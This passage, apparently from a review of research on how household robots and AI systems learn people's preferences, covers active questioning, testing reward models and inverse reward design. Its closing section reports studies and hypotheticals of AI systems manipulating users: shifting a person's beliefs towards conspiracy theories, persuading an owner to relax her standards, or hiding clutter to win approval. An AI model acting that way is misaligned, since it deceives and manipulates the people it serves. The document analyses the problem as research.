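They also used workload ratings from 0 to 100 to check whether answering questions takes less effort than giving demonstrations. In an earlier study, 12 other people had corrected a robot by moving its arm. Physical demand averaged 31.7 for them and 3.8 for people answering questions with explanations. Overall workload was 24.2 for demonstrations and 17.4 for questions with explanations, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. Without physical demand, the figures were 22.7 and 20.1. Questions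 without explanations scored about 25 overall, no better than demonstrations. Answering questions clearly takes less physical effort, but there is little evidence that it takes less mental effort.

### Asking in words

Comparisons limit the person to the options the robot shows her. A language model can ask about anything, including rooms that don't exist. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) call this approach *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They had GPT-4 invent borderline cases for the person to judge, ask yes-or-no questions, or ask open questions. For a household robot, these might be "Is a tidy room with crumbs under the table clean?", "Do you mind dishes left overnight?" and "What bothers you first when you come home?"

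The experiments involved 388 people and three topics: which articles they would read, when stealing a loaf of bread is ethical, and which email addresses a website should accept. Each person spent up to five minutes answering questions, labelling examples or writing a description of their preferences. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new cases. Asking questions improved its predictions on all three topics, although for email addresses only asking people to judge invented cases helped significantly. GATE beat the written descriptions in six of ten comparisons, and people found it no more demanding than writing. Yes-or-no questions beat the descriptions on every topic, though the evidence was weak for the topic of stealing bread.

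Predictions of which email addresses a person would accept were slightly worse using that person's written description than using no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. Asking the person to judge an invented address can expose such a mismatch before the agent acts on the written rule.

GPT-4 chose these questions without calculating how informative they were. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) estimates each question's information gain from the language model's own predictions. This substantially outperformed plain prompting at 20 Questions and at inferring users' preferences. Another approach is to train the model to ask better questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024) repeatedly trains a model on its own most useful questions, and after questioning, the trained model usually gives better answers than the original.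 But the skill may not transfer to new tasks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trained models to copy an ideal Bayesian questioner and found that what they learned did not carry over to a task left out of the training.

*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much well-chosen questions add to what other people's preferences already reveal, using simulated users who wanted different styles of explanation. Its system, CAPE, learns from other users which preferences go together, then asks five questions chosen for information gain or uncertainty. If someone strongly dislikes a conversational tone, for example, it may next ask about formal definitions. On a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is one written with full knowledge of the user, CAPE averaged 80.8, while assuming the average preferences without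 asking anything scored about 75.5. Five adaptively chosen questions did as well as six random ones, so choosing them adaptively saved only about one question.

So most of CAPE's score came from knowing other people's preferences. Adaptive questions should matter more for an owner who is unlike most people, but these averages don't show how much more. Asking badly can also make answers worse. Bose and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which 29% of leading models' attempts to elicit preferences led to answers that suited the user less well than a generic one.

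### Interrupting the owner

A good question can be asked at a bad time. The system in *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) sees through a person's smart glasses and asks about the objects they are handling. If the object is a cup, the system looks up chores involving cups in a catalogue of household tasks and keeps those the robot can do. A language model then identifies what the robot would need to learn from this person to do them. It generates two possible answers to each question and explains how each would change what the robot did. It scores every remaining question from 0 to 2 for relevance to what the person is doing and from 0 to 2 for usefulness, multiplies the scores, and asks the question with the highest product. If every product is zero, it asks nothing.

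In a laboratory arranged as a home, 18 people put away three sets of five objects. With one set they decided what to teach the robot, with another the robot asked questions afterwards, and with the third it asked while they worked. The table gives their average ratings of the burden, from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest).

| Burden | Person decided what to teach | Robot asked afterwards | Robot asked during tidying |
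|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still lacked | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the situation | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |

When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to guess what it needed to know. One participant hadn't realised that it might need to know what a laptop was for until it asked. Questions during tidying were easier to place in context but seemed to interrupt people more, although the evidence for the interruption was weak. Overall workload hardly differed. Eleven people preferred questions during tidying, five preferred to answer them afterwards and two preferred to teach the robot without being asked.

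No single timing for the robot's questions suited everyone. One person wanted to be asked on the spot only about objects without a fixed place, and another wanted to pause the questions when busy. All the participants were between 19 and 33 and handled objects supplied by the researchers. The study measured how teaching the robot felt, so it doesn't show whether the robot tidied better afterwards.

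### Watching instead of asking

Watching takes none of the owner's time, but it usually reveals less than asking. Suppose the robot is undecided between F and "both", and one evening the room is untidy but spotless. The owner tidies it with probability 0.9 if she minds clutter and 0.4 if she doesn't. Watching her then provides 0.21 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for asking her, so the robot learns nearly as much from three such evenings as from one answer. It might as well wait if untidy but spotless rooms are common and nothing urgent depends on the difference, but it should ask if they come up only twice a year. It should also ask sooner when a wrong guess would have serious consequences.

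Watching a person can also help the robot ask a better question. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), a robot notes which tasks a person does alone and which they hand over, and rates each task for demands such as lifting, bending and reaching. If the person then makes a vague request, such as "help me with the laundry", the robot identifies relevant ways to help, ranks them by the kinds of task this person usually hands over, and asks whether the person wants the top one. For someone who had asked for help with bending, it most often offered to pick up a sock from the floor, and for someone who had asked for help with heavy things, it offered to fetch the detergent.

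In three scenarios with ten trials each, at least one of the robot's top two offers was useful and fitted the person's pattern in 9, 10 and 10 trials. Without the model of the person's preferences, the offers missed the pattern in most trials of two scenarios. But the robot took about a minute to make its offers, and by then a person standing at the washing machine would probably have started it. With less thinking, the robot took 20 to 24 seconds and made good offers in 8, 10 and 7 trials. It had needed eight clear requests in each scenario to learn the pattern, and the researchers judged the offers themselves. Doing a task alone is also ambiguous evidence of whether a person wants help. She may bend down to weed the garden because she enjoys gardening, or carry the shopping because she didn't think to ask.

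### When the right feature is not on the list

The robot always calculates information gain over a list of hypotheses, so its questions can't lead it to a standard that isn't on the list. Suppose an owner cares about the smell of the kitchen bin, but her robot's list contains only dirt and clutter. Under every hypothesis on the list, she would judge two rooms that differ only in smell to be the same. Asking her to compare those rooms would reveal her standard, but the robot calculates that the question has zero information gain and will never ask it.

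Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, measured the effect with simulated people who used features the learner couldn't see. As more features were missing, the learner became less accurate and chosen questions had less advantage over random ones. A similar problem arose when the learner had all the features but assumed a weighted sum, while the simulated person followed if-then rules. With few features, chosen questions then did no better than random ones, and sometimes did worse. A rule that toys may stay on the floor until bedtime would cause the same problem. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) also criticises earlier active methods for handling only weighted sums of preset features, and shows that false answers easily mislead them.

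An open question lets the person answer with something the robot hadn't considered. If the robot asks what is wrong with the room and she says "the bin smells", it can add smell to its list. But open questions are harder to choose well. *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents* (2026) points out that the usual way to calculate a question's value needs competing hypotheses to distinguish, and that the classical alternative, which values information by how much it improves a decision, needs a decision. A robot that asks "Is there anything I'm missing?" has neither, so it can't calculate whether the question is worth the person's time. The answer may not be enough, either, because a robot that can't detect smells will still need her to say when the bin smells, or will have to empty it every evening.

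## How can a wrong notion be found before it does harm?

A robot whose list of hypotheses leaves out smell won't discover the mistake through its own questions, so its owner or designers have to look for it. They can collect more of the owner's judgements and count how many the reward model predicts correctly, but this test can miss the mistake. The reward models of Tien and colleagues passed this test and still led to bad behaviour. If one room in a thousand has a rug over a stain, a tester would need about 3,000 judgements for a 95% chance of meeting one such room.

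Watching the robot at work is also a weak test. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, explain why with three outcomes, A, B and C. Suppose an owner most wants her letters filed (A), would accept a pile on the desk (B), and would hate to find them in the bin (C). A robot that has wrongly learned to prefer the bin to the desk will still file every letter while the drawer has room, and will put letters in the bin only once the drawer is full. Bad behaviour isn't proof of a wrong reward function either, because a robot with the right one may behave badly if its training went wrong.

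### Building cases that separate the features

A tester who suspects that a model has confused two features can build cases where they don't occur together, as the colour-swap test did for size and redness. To check whether a reward model tracks dirt or only visible specks, the tester can use one room with a stain under the rug and another with a clean, speckled carpet. A model that scores the first as clean or the second as dirty has learned the wrong feature. These two rooms can reveal an error that might not show up in thousands of random ones, but only if somebody has thought of the confusion.

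A computer can search for such cases instead. The method in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) generates imaginary behaviour that the current reward model scores highly and shows it to the person before any agent acts on the model. In a simple navigation task, the reward models trained by other methods favoured moving up and to the right even past the goal, much as the feeding robot learned to push the spoon past the mouth. The reward model trained with the imaginary examples rarely scored a neutral or unsafe position as good. In a home, the method would need realistic pictures of rooms that don't exist yet, and the owner could still miss a stain that the picture doesn't show.

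### Finding out what drives the score

Another test is to change one input at a time and see how the score changes. If painting the crumbs out of a picture leaves the score unchanged but dimming the lights raises it, the score probably depends on how clearly the camera captures the scene. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) explores ways to inspect a learned reward, but warns that they are "not guaranteed" to reveal problems and could give engineers a false sense of security.

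In the reaching task, for example, someone who ranked the inputs by their effect on the recorded behaviour would have placed joint speed near the bottom, although it led the agent to spin its arm. Inspection also can't show the influence of an input that the model never had, such as smell.

### Measuring the distance between reward functions

Researchers who know the true reward function, as they do in simulations, can compare the learned one with it directly. Two functions may look different and still call for the same behaviour, because one is a multiple of the other or differs only by potential shaping, the kind of extra reward that cancels out over time. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance, *EPIC* (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), that ignores such differences. Its first step removes the shaping by replacing the reward R for moving from situation s to s′ through action a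 with

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are situations and actions drawn at random, E is the average over them, and γ is the discount factor. If shaping lowers the first term for every move out of s, it raises the term −R(s, A, S′) by the same amount, and the two cancel. The second step computes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of moves and turns it into a distance:

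distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The result is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

The distance depends heavily on the choice of sample. For an example using the second step alone, suppose a filthy room, a half-clean room and a clean room are worth 0, 1 and 2 to the owner, and the reward model gives them the same scores. The distance over those three rooms is 0. Now add a room with a stain under the rug, which is worth 0 to her but which the model scores 2. If the four rooms are equally common in the sample, the distance is 0.52. If only one room in a thousand has a hidden stain, the distance is about 0.04, although the model is just as wrong about that room.

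Gleave and colleagues built a reward function with this kind of fault and called it Mirage. In a maze, it matched the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gave a higher reward than at the real goal. They used three samples of movement to measure how far Mirage, and rewards learned by other methods, were from the true reward.

| Reward function | Distance, random movement | Distance, expert movement | Distance, a mixture | Score of an agent trained on it |
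|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

Random movement rarely reached the spot and the expert had no reason to go there, so Mirage looked better than any learned reward on samples from either one alone. Mixing the two exposed the problem, because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves then took it off the expert's route. A tester of household robots might do the same by sampling rooms during competent cleaning with occasional mistakes.

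Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour, even in a new environment. But the limit is proportional to a number K, which measures how much more often the trained agents make some move than that move appears in the sample. If a robot hides stains a hundred times as often as this happens in the sample, K is at least 100 and the limit is at least a hundred times looser.

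Later work found further weaknesses. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that the random combinations in the first step can lie far outside the model's training data, where its scores are inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of the EPIC type is "sound". Roughly, this means that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst behaviour. Two reward functions can agree about impossible moves, such as dirt vanishing by itself, and that agreement can hide their disagreement about possible ones. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with samples that contain only a few of the possible moves.

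With a real owner, there is no true reward function to compare the learned one with. Gleave and colleagues suggest training several models with different methods or data and trusting the largest group of models that agree. That helps against random errors, but models trained on the same fifty rooms could all make the same mistake of judging cleanliness by visible dirt.

### Do people notice errors in a rule?

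If a robot can state its rule in words, as TidyBot does, it can ask the owner to approve it, but this assumes that she would notice a mistake. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested whether people do, using rules written in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must happen and when. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 pairs of a game map and a rule for a robot playing capture the flag. For each pair, they decided whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey it.

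On average, participants were right 45% of the time, where guessing among the three answers would give 33%. They tended to approve rules, so they were usually right about sound ones but wrong more often than right about those that allowed the robot to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. An owner checking the rule "put loose papers in the recycling" might likewise think of leaflets and forget an unpaid bill.

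Neither translating the rules into English nor drawing them as decision trees significantly improved accuracy, though people preferred the English. People were almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones, so their confidence was little use as a warning. The 13 participants familiar with formal logic were very confident whether they were right or wrong.

*STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to that study, tried making people work harder before they answered. Some of the 55 participants had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rule before they could approve it, or one losing route that obeyed it before they could reject it. For some of these participants, a program also checked that their routes obeyed the rule. Neither group did significantly better than people who simply answered. Overall accuracy was 65%, but this isn't directly comparable with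 the earlier 45%, because there were now only two possible answers and guessing would have given 50%.

People can also be wrong about their own standards, though an owner may find it easier to judge a rule about her own living room than these rules for an unfamiliar game. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) collected 750 choices from 50 people about which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft. Afterwards the participants ranked urgency as the most important of four factors, but it had almost no correlation with how often they picked an email, while the effort of writing the email had a correlation of about 0.6. Weighting the factors by what people said predicted 57.7% of the choices, slightly less than weighting them equally (58.9%). Weighting them by behaviour predicted 61.3%.

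The gaps are small, and the participants may have been less mistaken than this suggests. They ranked effort only just behind urgency, and they seemed to favour help with urgent emails when these were routine but not when they were novel. Such opposite effects can cancel out in an average. Even so, the owner's approval of "you mostly care about clutter" is weak evidence that it is true.

Reacting to a particular case may be easier than checking a rule. In *CEDAR* (2026), a person corrects a learned rule by supplying a *counterexample*, a sequence of events that the rule classifies wrongly. The system stores each rule as an automaton, a set of states with conditions for moving between them, which a computer can check exactly. In the video game Minecraft, the system needed eight counterexamples to learn a rule about sleeping at night and five to learn one about mining only at night. One of the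 researchers supplied them all, so the experiment doesn't show how well an ordinary user would do. A wrong counterexample can also teach the system a wrong rule, which the computer will still check exactly.

A robot could show the owner a picture of the room as it plans to leave it, instead of showing her rules. She will probably notice if her cushions are on the wrong chair. But she can't tell from a picture of a tidy desk whether her papers will be in a drawer or in the bin, so the robot should also show where it plans to put anything it removes.

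### Choosing what to do while in doubt

Since any test can miss an error, the robot also needs a way to act sensibly when it may be wrong. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance that its owner wants the loose papers in the living room gone and a 10% chance that she wants them left where they are. Throwing them away is worth +1 if she wants them gone and −20 if she doesn't. Stacking them on the desk is worth +0.8 or −1 in the same two cases, and leaving them is worth 0.

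| Action | If she wants them gone (90%) | If she doesn't (10%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin the papers | +1 | −20 | −1.1 |
| Stack them on the desk | +0.8 | −1 | 0.62 |
| Leave them | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 0.2 | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ask first, at a cost of 0.3 | +0.7 | −0.3 | 0.6 |

If the robot acted only on the most probable hypothesis, it would bin the papers, which is the worst choice. If asking carries a penalty of 0.2, the robot should ask, then bin the papers or leave them depending on the answer. If the penalty is 0.3, perhaps because she is on the phone, it should stack them instead. Asking and stacking are equally good at a penalty of 0.28. If the robot cannot ask, it needs to be about 99% sure before binning is better than stacking.

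The figures for asking assume that she always answers correctly. Suppose instead that one answer in ten is wrong. If she says "throw them out", the robot is 98.8% sure that she wants them thrown out. That still isn't enough to justify doing it, so the robot would stack them, as it would have done without asking. If she says "leave them", it is 50% sure that she wants them left, and should leave them. Before any deduction for the question itself, asking is now worth 0.638, only 0.018 more than stacking straight away.

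The calculation is also reliable only if the 90% is. In an earlier example, the robot misread ten approving remarks and became 99.8% sure of something it had no evidence for. If it were that sure about the papers, it would throw them away.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

Sometimes the robot already has a reward function from its designer, who may have overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefers it to keep to dirt paths rather than grass. She writes a reward function that works well on the terrain she has in mind, but it doesn't penalise lava, because she never thought of it. When the robot meets lava, it drives straight through.

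*Inverse reward design* treats her function as evidence about what she wants instead of as a definition of it. The method assumes that she was likely to choose a reward function if it led to good behaviour in the training environment, by her true standards:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. Since the training environment had no lava, a true reward that penalises lava explains her choice as well as one that ignores it or even favours it. The robot therefore stays uncertain about lava, while it becomes fairly confident about grass.

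Uncertainty alone doesn't stop a robot from taking a risk. Suppose a household robot can save time worth 2 points by driving over a half-finished jigsaw, something its designer never considered. The robot thinks driving over the jigsaw is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 in itself. These average to zero, so the shortcut has an expected value of +2 and the robot takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. The shortcut could be worth −8, so the robot goes round. The robot didn't need this rule for the binned papers, because it already knew that a mistake there would be harmful.

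In simulated grids, the researchers compared this robot with one that took the stated reward literally. Lava covered 5% of the test maps and never appeared in training. The cautious robot entered lava much less often, even when it had no lava detector and perceived each square only as 50 numbers. When two sensors had always agreed during training but disagreed about some new squares, it headed for a target that both recognised. Avoiding lava was harder when the robot first classified every square as dirt, grass or target, because it then sometimes mistook lava for the target.

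The worst case also needs a point of comparison, since a reward of −8 means little by itself. If the robot compares each plan with staying where it is, it tends to stay put whenever it is very uncertain. In these experiments, comparing plans with typical behaviour from training worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to the training ones. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) adds repeated queries to the designer, so that the robot can resolve some of its uncertainty instead of only avoiding what it is uncertain about.

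The inference depends on a model of how the designer makes mistakes. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small, specially constructed biases in a person's behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the person. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) objects to the search for one "true" reward function, because what people ask for also reflects what they believe about the agent. For example, if an owner tells her robot never to touch paper because she thinks it can't tell letters from leaflets, the robot would be wrong to infer that she values the leaflets.

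### Keeping several readings of the same lesson

An agent using inverse reward design considers a range of rewards and avoids whatever they score differently. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the argument about Occam's razor, proposes that the agent should work out a few distinct meanings that its training could have had. He calls this *concept extrapolation*, which means safely extending a concept learned in a narrow setting to a wider one. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he describes the problem it addresses as "model splintering", which happens when the concepts behind a goal break down. He gives the example of physicists, who had to carry their old results over into a new framework when the ether turned out not to exist.

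A robot trained on rooms where all the dirt was visible could keep both "no visible dirt" and "no dirt" as possible goals. The two goals differ only when some dirt is hidden, such as a stain under a rug. When the robot meets or imagines such a case, it could show the owner one picture of a hidden stain and one of a scrubbed floor and ask which she means by "clean". Her answer would settle how to treat every hidden stain.

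*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on the video game in which agents learn to run to the right instead of collecting the coin. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, without any reward. From this it produced two possible rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. The researchers compared four agents on 50,000 new levels.

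| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, jumping at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| Pursues the average of the two possible rewards | 65.42% |
| Pursues the one a person picked from two images | 71.70% |

A single answer from a person raised success by about six points compared with pursuing both rewards. The agent that received it would turn back for a coin it had passed, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. Unlike the standard agent, it had also practised for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using its own estimate of the reward, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. The algorithm is proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check. CoinRun also has only one obvious ambiguity, between two possible goals, while a living room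 could have dozens.

### What caution costs and what it misses

A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, which their robot would avoid just as it avoids lava. In a home, if one object in twenty is new to the robot, a chore involving 20 objects has a 64% chance of including at least one new object. A robot that stopped each time would leave most such chores unfinished, and one that asked each time would soon exhaust its owner. It needs to distinguish new things that could matter to its owner from ones that couldn't, such as a new brand of soap. That again requires some knowledge of her standard.

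Caution also protects only against possibilities on the robot's list. "Inverse Reward Design" says that its method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes something close to the true reward. Suppose the papers on the floor are receipts that the owner spent an evening putting in order for her tax return. Stacking them looked safe because the worst outcome under the robot's hypotheses was −1. For her, stacking destroys the order and is worth perhaps −10. Neither hypothesis includes the order of the papers, so no calculation over the two hypotheses could show that leaving the papers alone would be better.

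The robot can look for signs that its list is incomplete. Suppose it expects the owner to misjudge one room in ten, but even its best hypothesis makes four of her last ten judgements look like mistakes. If that hypothesis were right, she would make four or more mistakes only about 1.3% of the time, so the robot should stop treating her answers as errors and ask an open question. The check works for features that come up often, but it may come too late for rare ones. The owner lays out her receipts once a year, so the robot may not hear her judge them until it has already stacked them.

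## What if the person's standard is inconsistent or changes?

The methods so far assume that one fixed standard lies behind a person's judgements. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) objects that a system trained this way keeps optimising for a snapshot of people's preferences while the people and the world around them change. An owner can even seem to contradict herself within a week. Suppose that on Monday the robot hears that a tidy room with crumbs on the floor is clean, and on Saturday it hears that the same room, with the same crumbs, is messy. There are at least four possible explanations:

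- *Error*: she didn't notice the crumbs on Monday.
- *Circumstances*: guests are coming on Saturday evening, and she minds crumbs only when she has guests.
- *Change*: her baby began to crawl on Thursday, and she has minded crumbs ever since.
- *Disagreement*: Monday's verdict came from her husband, who has never minded crumbs.

The robot should learn something different in each case. Suppose it starts out 50% sure that a person minds crumbs, and expects one verdict in ten to be wrong.

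| Explanation | What the robot should now believe | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 50% that she minds crumbs, because the verdicts cancel out | Ask again |
| Circumstances | 90% that she minds them before guests come, 10% that she minds them on other days | Sweep before guests come |
| Change | 90% that she minds them now | Sweep from now on |
| Disagreement | 90% that she minds them, 10% that her husband does | Find out whose standard applies |

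The robot usually has to infer the explanation too. If she has one fixed standard, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the probability of this pair is 0.09. If the verdicts come from two unrelated standards, it is 0.25. The clash therefore favours two standards by nearly three to one, but it can't show whether guests, the baby or the husband explains them. A third verdict can help. On the following Monday, when no guests are coming, the probability that she calls a room with crumbs clean is 0.82 if guests explain the clash and 0.18 if her standard has changed for good. To use such evidence, the robot has to record who spoke, when, and what was going on in the house. TAACo records circumstances such as guests.

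No number of judgements can settle whether the robot should follow the owner or her husband. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly distinguishes between finding out what people want, keeping up as that changes, and deciding what to aim for.

### Does she have a preference before the robot asks?

All four explanations assume that people have a standard before they judge. Psychologists including Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein argue that people often construct a preference when asked for it, instead of retrieving one they already hold. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews the evidence. In a classic experiment reported by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they read how many patients survived than when they read how many died, although the probabilities were identical. The wording shouldn't affect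 someone with a settled preference. A robot asking whether it may stop cleaning might get a similar effect by first saying "nine tenths of the floor is clean" instead of "a tenth of the floor is dirty".

Choosing can also change what people want. Kanwal and Tran cite studies in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected one less, mostly when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. If a robot asks an owner where she wants the cushions and she has never thought about it, she may come to prefer a spot because she chose it.

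The opposing view is that people have stable preferences but make noisy choices. The Bradley–Terry model is based on this view, as are the random-utility models that market researchers use. In random-utility models, a person has a fixed value for each option, chance adds or subtracts a little on each occasion, and the person picks the option with the highest total. Some evidence supports stability. In Marti and colleagues' study of word meanings, participants usually repeated their own answers, though within one session and with the same wording. Kanwal and Tran themselves report that abstract values, such as security and benevolence, are relatively persistent.

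The robot should act differently under the two views. If the owner's choices are only noisy, it should repeat its question and take the majority. If each answer has a 73% chance of naming the room she prefers, the majority of nine answers will be correct about 93% of the time. If the wording shapes her answer, repeating the same question won't remove that influence. Suppose she lets the robot stop 80% of the time with one wording and 40% of the time with the other. After a hundred answers to the first wording, the robot would be almost certain that she prefers to let it stop, even though she would refuse more often than not if asked with the second. It should therefore vary the wording and ask in the situation where it will use the answer. If her answers keep changing with the wording, it should choose an action she can easily undo.

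Defenders of stable preferences can reply that she has a real preference and one of the wordings misleads her. Her behaviour alone can't settle this, because separating preferences from errors always requires assumptions. On an intermediate view, she has a stable preference but is still discovering it, so the robot should give less weight to what she said in its first week.

### When should a rule change?

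In May 2026, *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* introduced CLIPR, which has an explicit procedure for deciding when new evidence should change what it has learned. It keeps a person's preferences as a numbered list of rules in ordinary language, such as "Always serve drinks cold". To write the list, a language model looks at sample requests and possible responses, then asks the person about any differences between the responses that it hasn't yet discussed with them.

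CLIPR then tracks how often the person accepts its decisions. It divides them into batches and considers asking for help when

m − a > α × s

Here a is the accuracy of the latest batch, m and s are the mean and standard deviation of all batches so far, and α was 1.5 in the main tests. Suppose the first four batches had accuracies of 80%, 90%, 80% and 90%. A fifth at 80% would be acceptable. If it were 50% instead, the mean of all five would be 78%, and the fifth would be 28 points below it, which exceeds the threshold of about 22. CLIPR then uses the language model to decide whether to examine the failures more closely, whether to ask the person about them, and whether the answer requires new rules. It adopts the new rules only if they would have done at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it made under the old ones.

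In tests with simulated users, CLIPR was about as accurate as the best alternative on one task and more accurate on the other two.

| Task | CLIPR | Best alternative | No information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous kitchen requests | 83.3% | 82.8% | 50.3% |
| Putting household objects away | 47.8% | 44.4% | 28.0% |
| Fetching objects | 67.1% | 60.3% | 30.8% |

CLIPR also called the language model up to 96% less often than a system that learns from every correction. Thirty people then tried CLIPR on kitchen scenarios. In familiar kinds of situation, it was right 84.0% of the time, against 69.5% for GATE, which keeps the conversation itself instead of writing rules. In unfamiliar situations, CLIPR was right 87.3% of the time and GATE 85.3%. Nearly all the participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately, but this is weak evidence because people readily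 approve faulty rules.

The researchers also had a simulated user give deliberately misleading answers. CLIPR accepted only 8 of the 33 revisions that followed, and its accuracy was 2 to 11 points higher than without the final check. The check gives some protection against errors. It also suits preferences that depend on circumstances, since a preference like "sweep up crumbs before guests come" fits both Monday's verdict and Saturday's.

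However, the same check can block a real change. Suppose the owner was happy for the robot to leave crumbs on 20 occasions before her baby started crawling, and has objected on all five occasions since. A rule to sweep every time would have been right in 5 of those 25 cases and the old rule in 20, so CLIPR would keep the old rule until she had objected 20 times. It would accept a rule that applied only from the day the baby started crawling, but the language model would have to propose one.

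CLIPR could also be slow to detect gradual change, because each poor batch lowers the mean and widens the spread. If accuracy started at 90% and fell by 5 points a batch, the drop wouldn't exceed the threshold before the eighth batch, when accuracy would be 55%. The designers acknowledge that they assume stable preferences and aim to correct mistakes in the initial conversation. None of their tests included a user who changed her mind.

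### Changing the owner instead of the room

A robot that keeps up with its owner's changing standard can also score well by changing that standard. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* warns that personalised systems might gradually shift what users want towards whatever is commercially or politically valuable. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which even a crude influence, altering what people saw, changed the emotions they expressed. Influence can also be deliberate and well meant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to state preferences in the form a learning system assumes.

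*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem using a reward function that depends on the person's state of mind, which the AI system can alter. In one example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would score this at −100 now, but at +100 once he believed them. A system that adds up the scores he gives at each step will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead, because the later scores of +100 outweigh the initial −100.

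A household robot could face a similar choice over crumbs. Suppose the owner's daily scores would be as follows:

| What the robot does | Her present standard | A more relaxed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps up the crumbs | 6 | 6 |
| Leaves them | 2 | 9 |
| Leaves them and tells her they are harmless | 1 | 9 |

If five days of reassurance permanently relax her standard, the best 30-day plan depends on which standard the robot uses to score each day.

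| Standard used for scoring | Sweeping every day | Persuading her, then leaving the crumbs | Existing method that resembles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one she holds that day | 180 | 230 | Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time |
| The one she holds at the end | 180 | 270 | Training chatbots on ratings of finished answers |
| The one she held at the start | 180 | 55 | Learning a reward model once, then maximising it |

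Judging the robot by her initial standard removes its incentive to persuade her, but the robot would also keep sweeping if she relaxed her standard on her own. Carroll and colleagues show that an AI system with this objective can even change people in ways they will dislike. In their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI system that serves his initial wish makes him a poet and keeps him one after he has come to hate it.

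Planning over shorter periods helps only partly. If the robot uses the standard she holds each day, persuading her is worthwhile only over 14 days or more. But a robot that plans for one evening might hide the clutter in a cupboard. That would please her that night, but the robot would lose her trust when she opened the door. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about clickbait, which raises engagement at first and lowers it later.

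They compare eight objectives and find that each can either reward undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be much use. Their most cautious proposal, ParetoUD, allows a plan only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every standard the person could come to hold. In the crumbs example, sweeping scores 6 under the relaxed standard and doing nothing scores 9, so the robot may not sweep. Persuasion scores 1 under the present standard and doing nothing scores 2, so the robot may not persuade her either and must leave the crumbs where they are.

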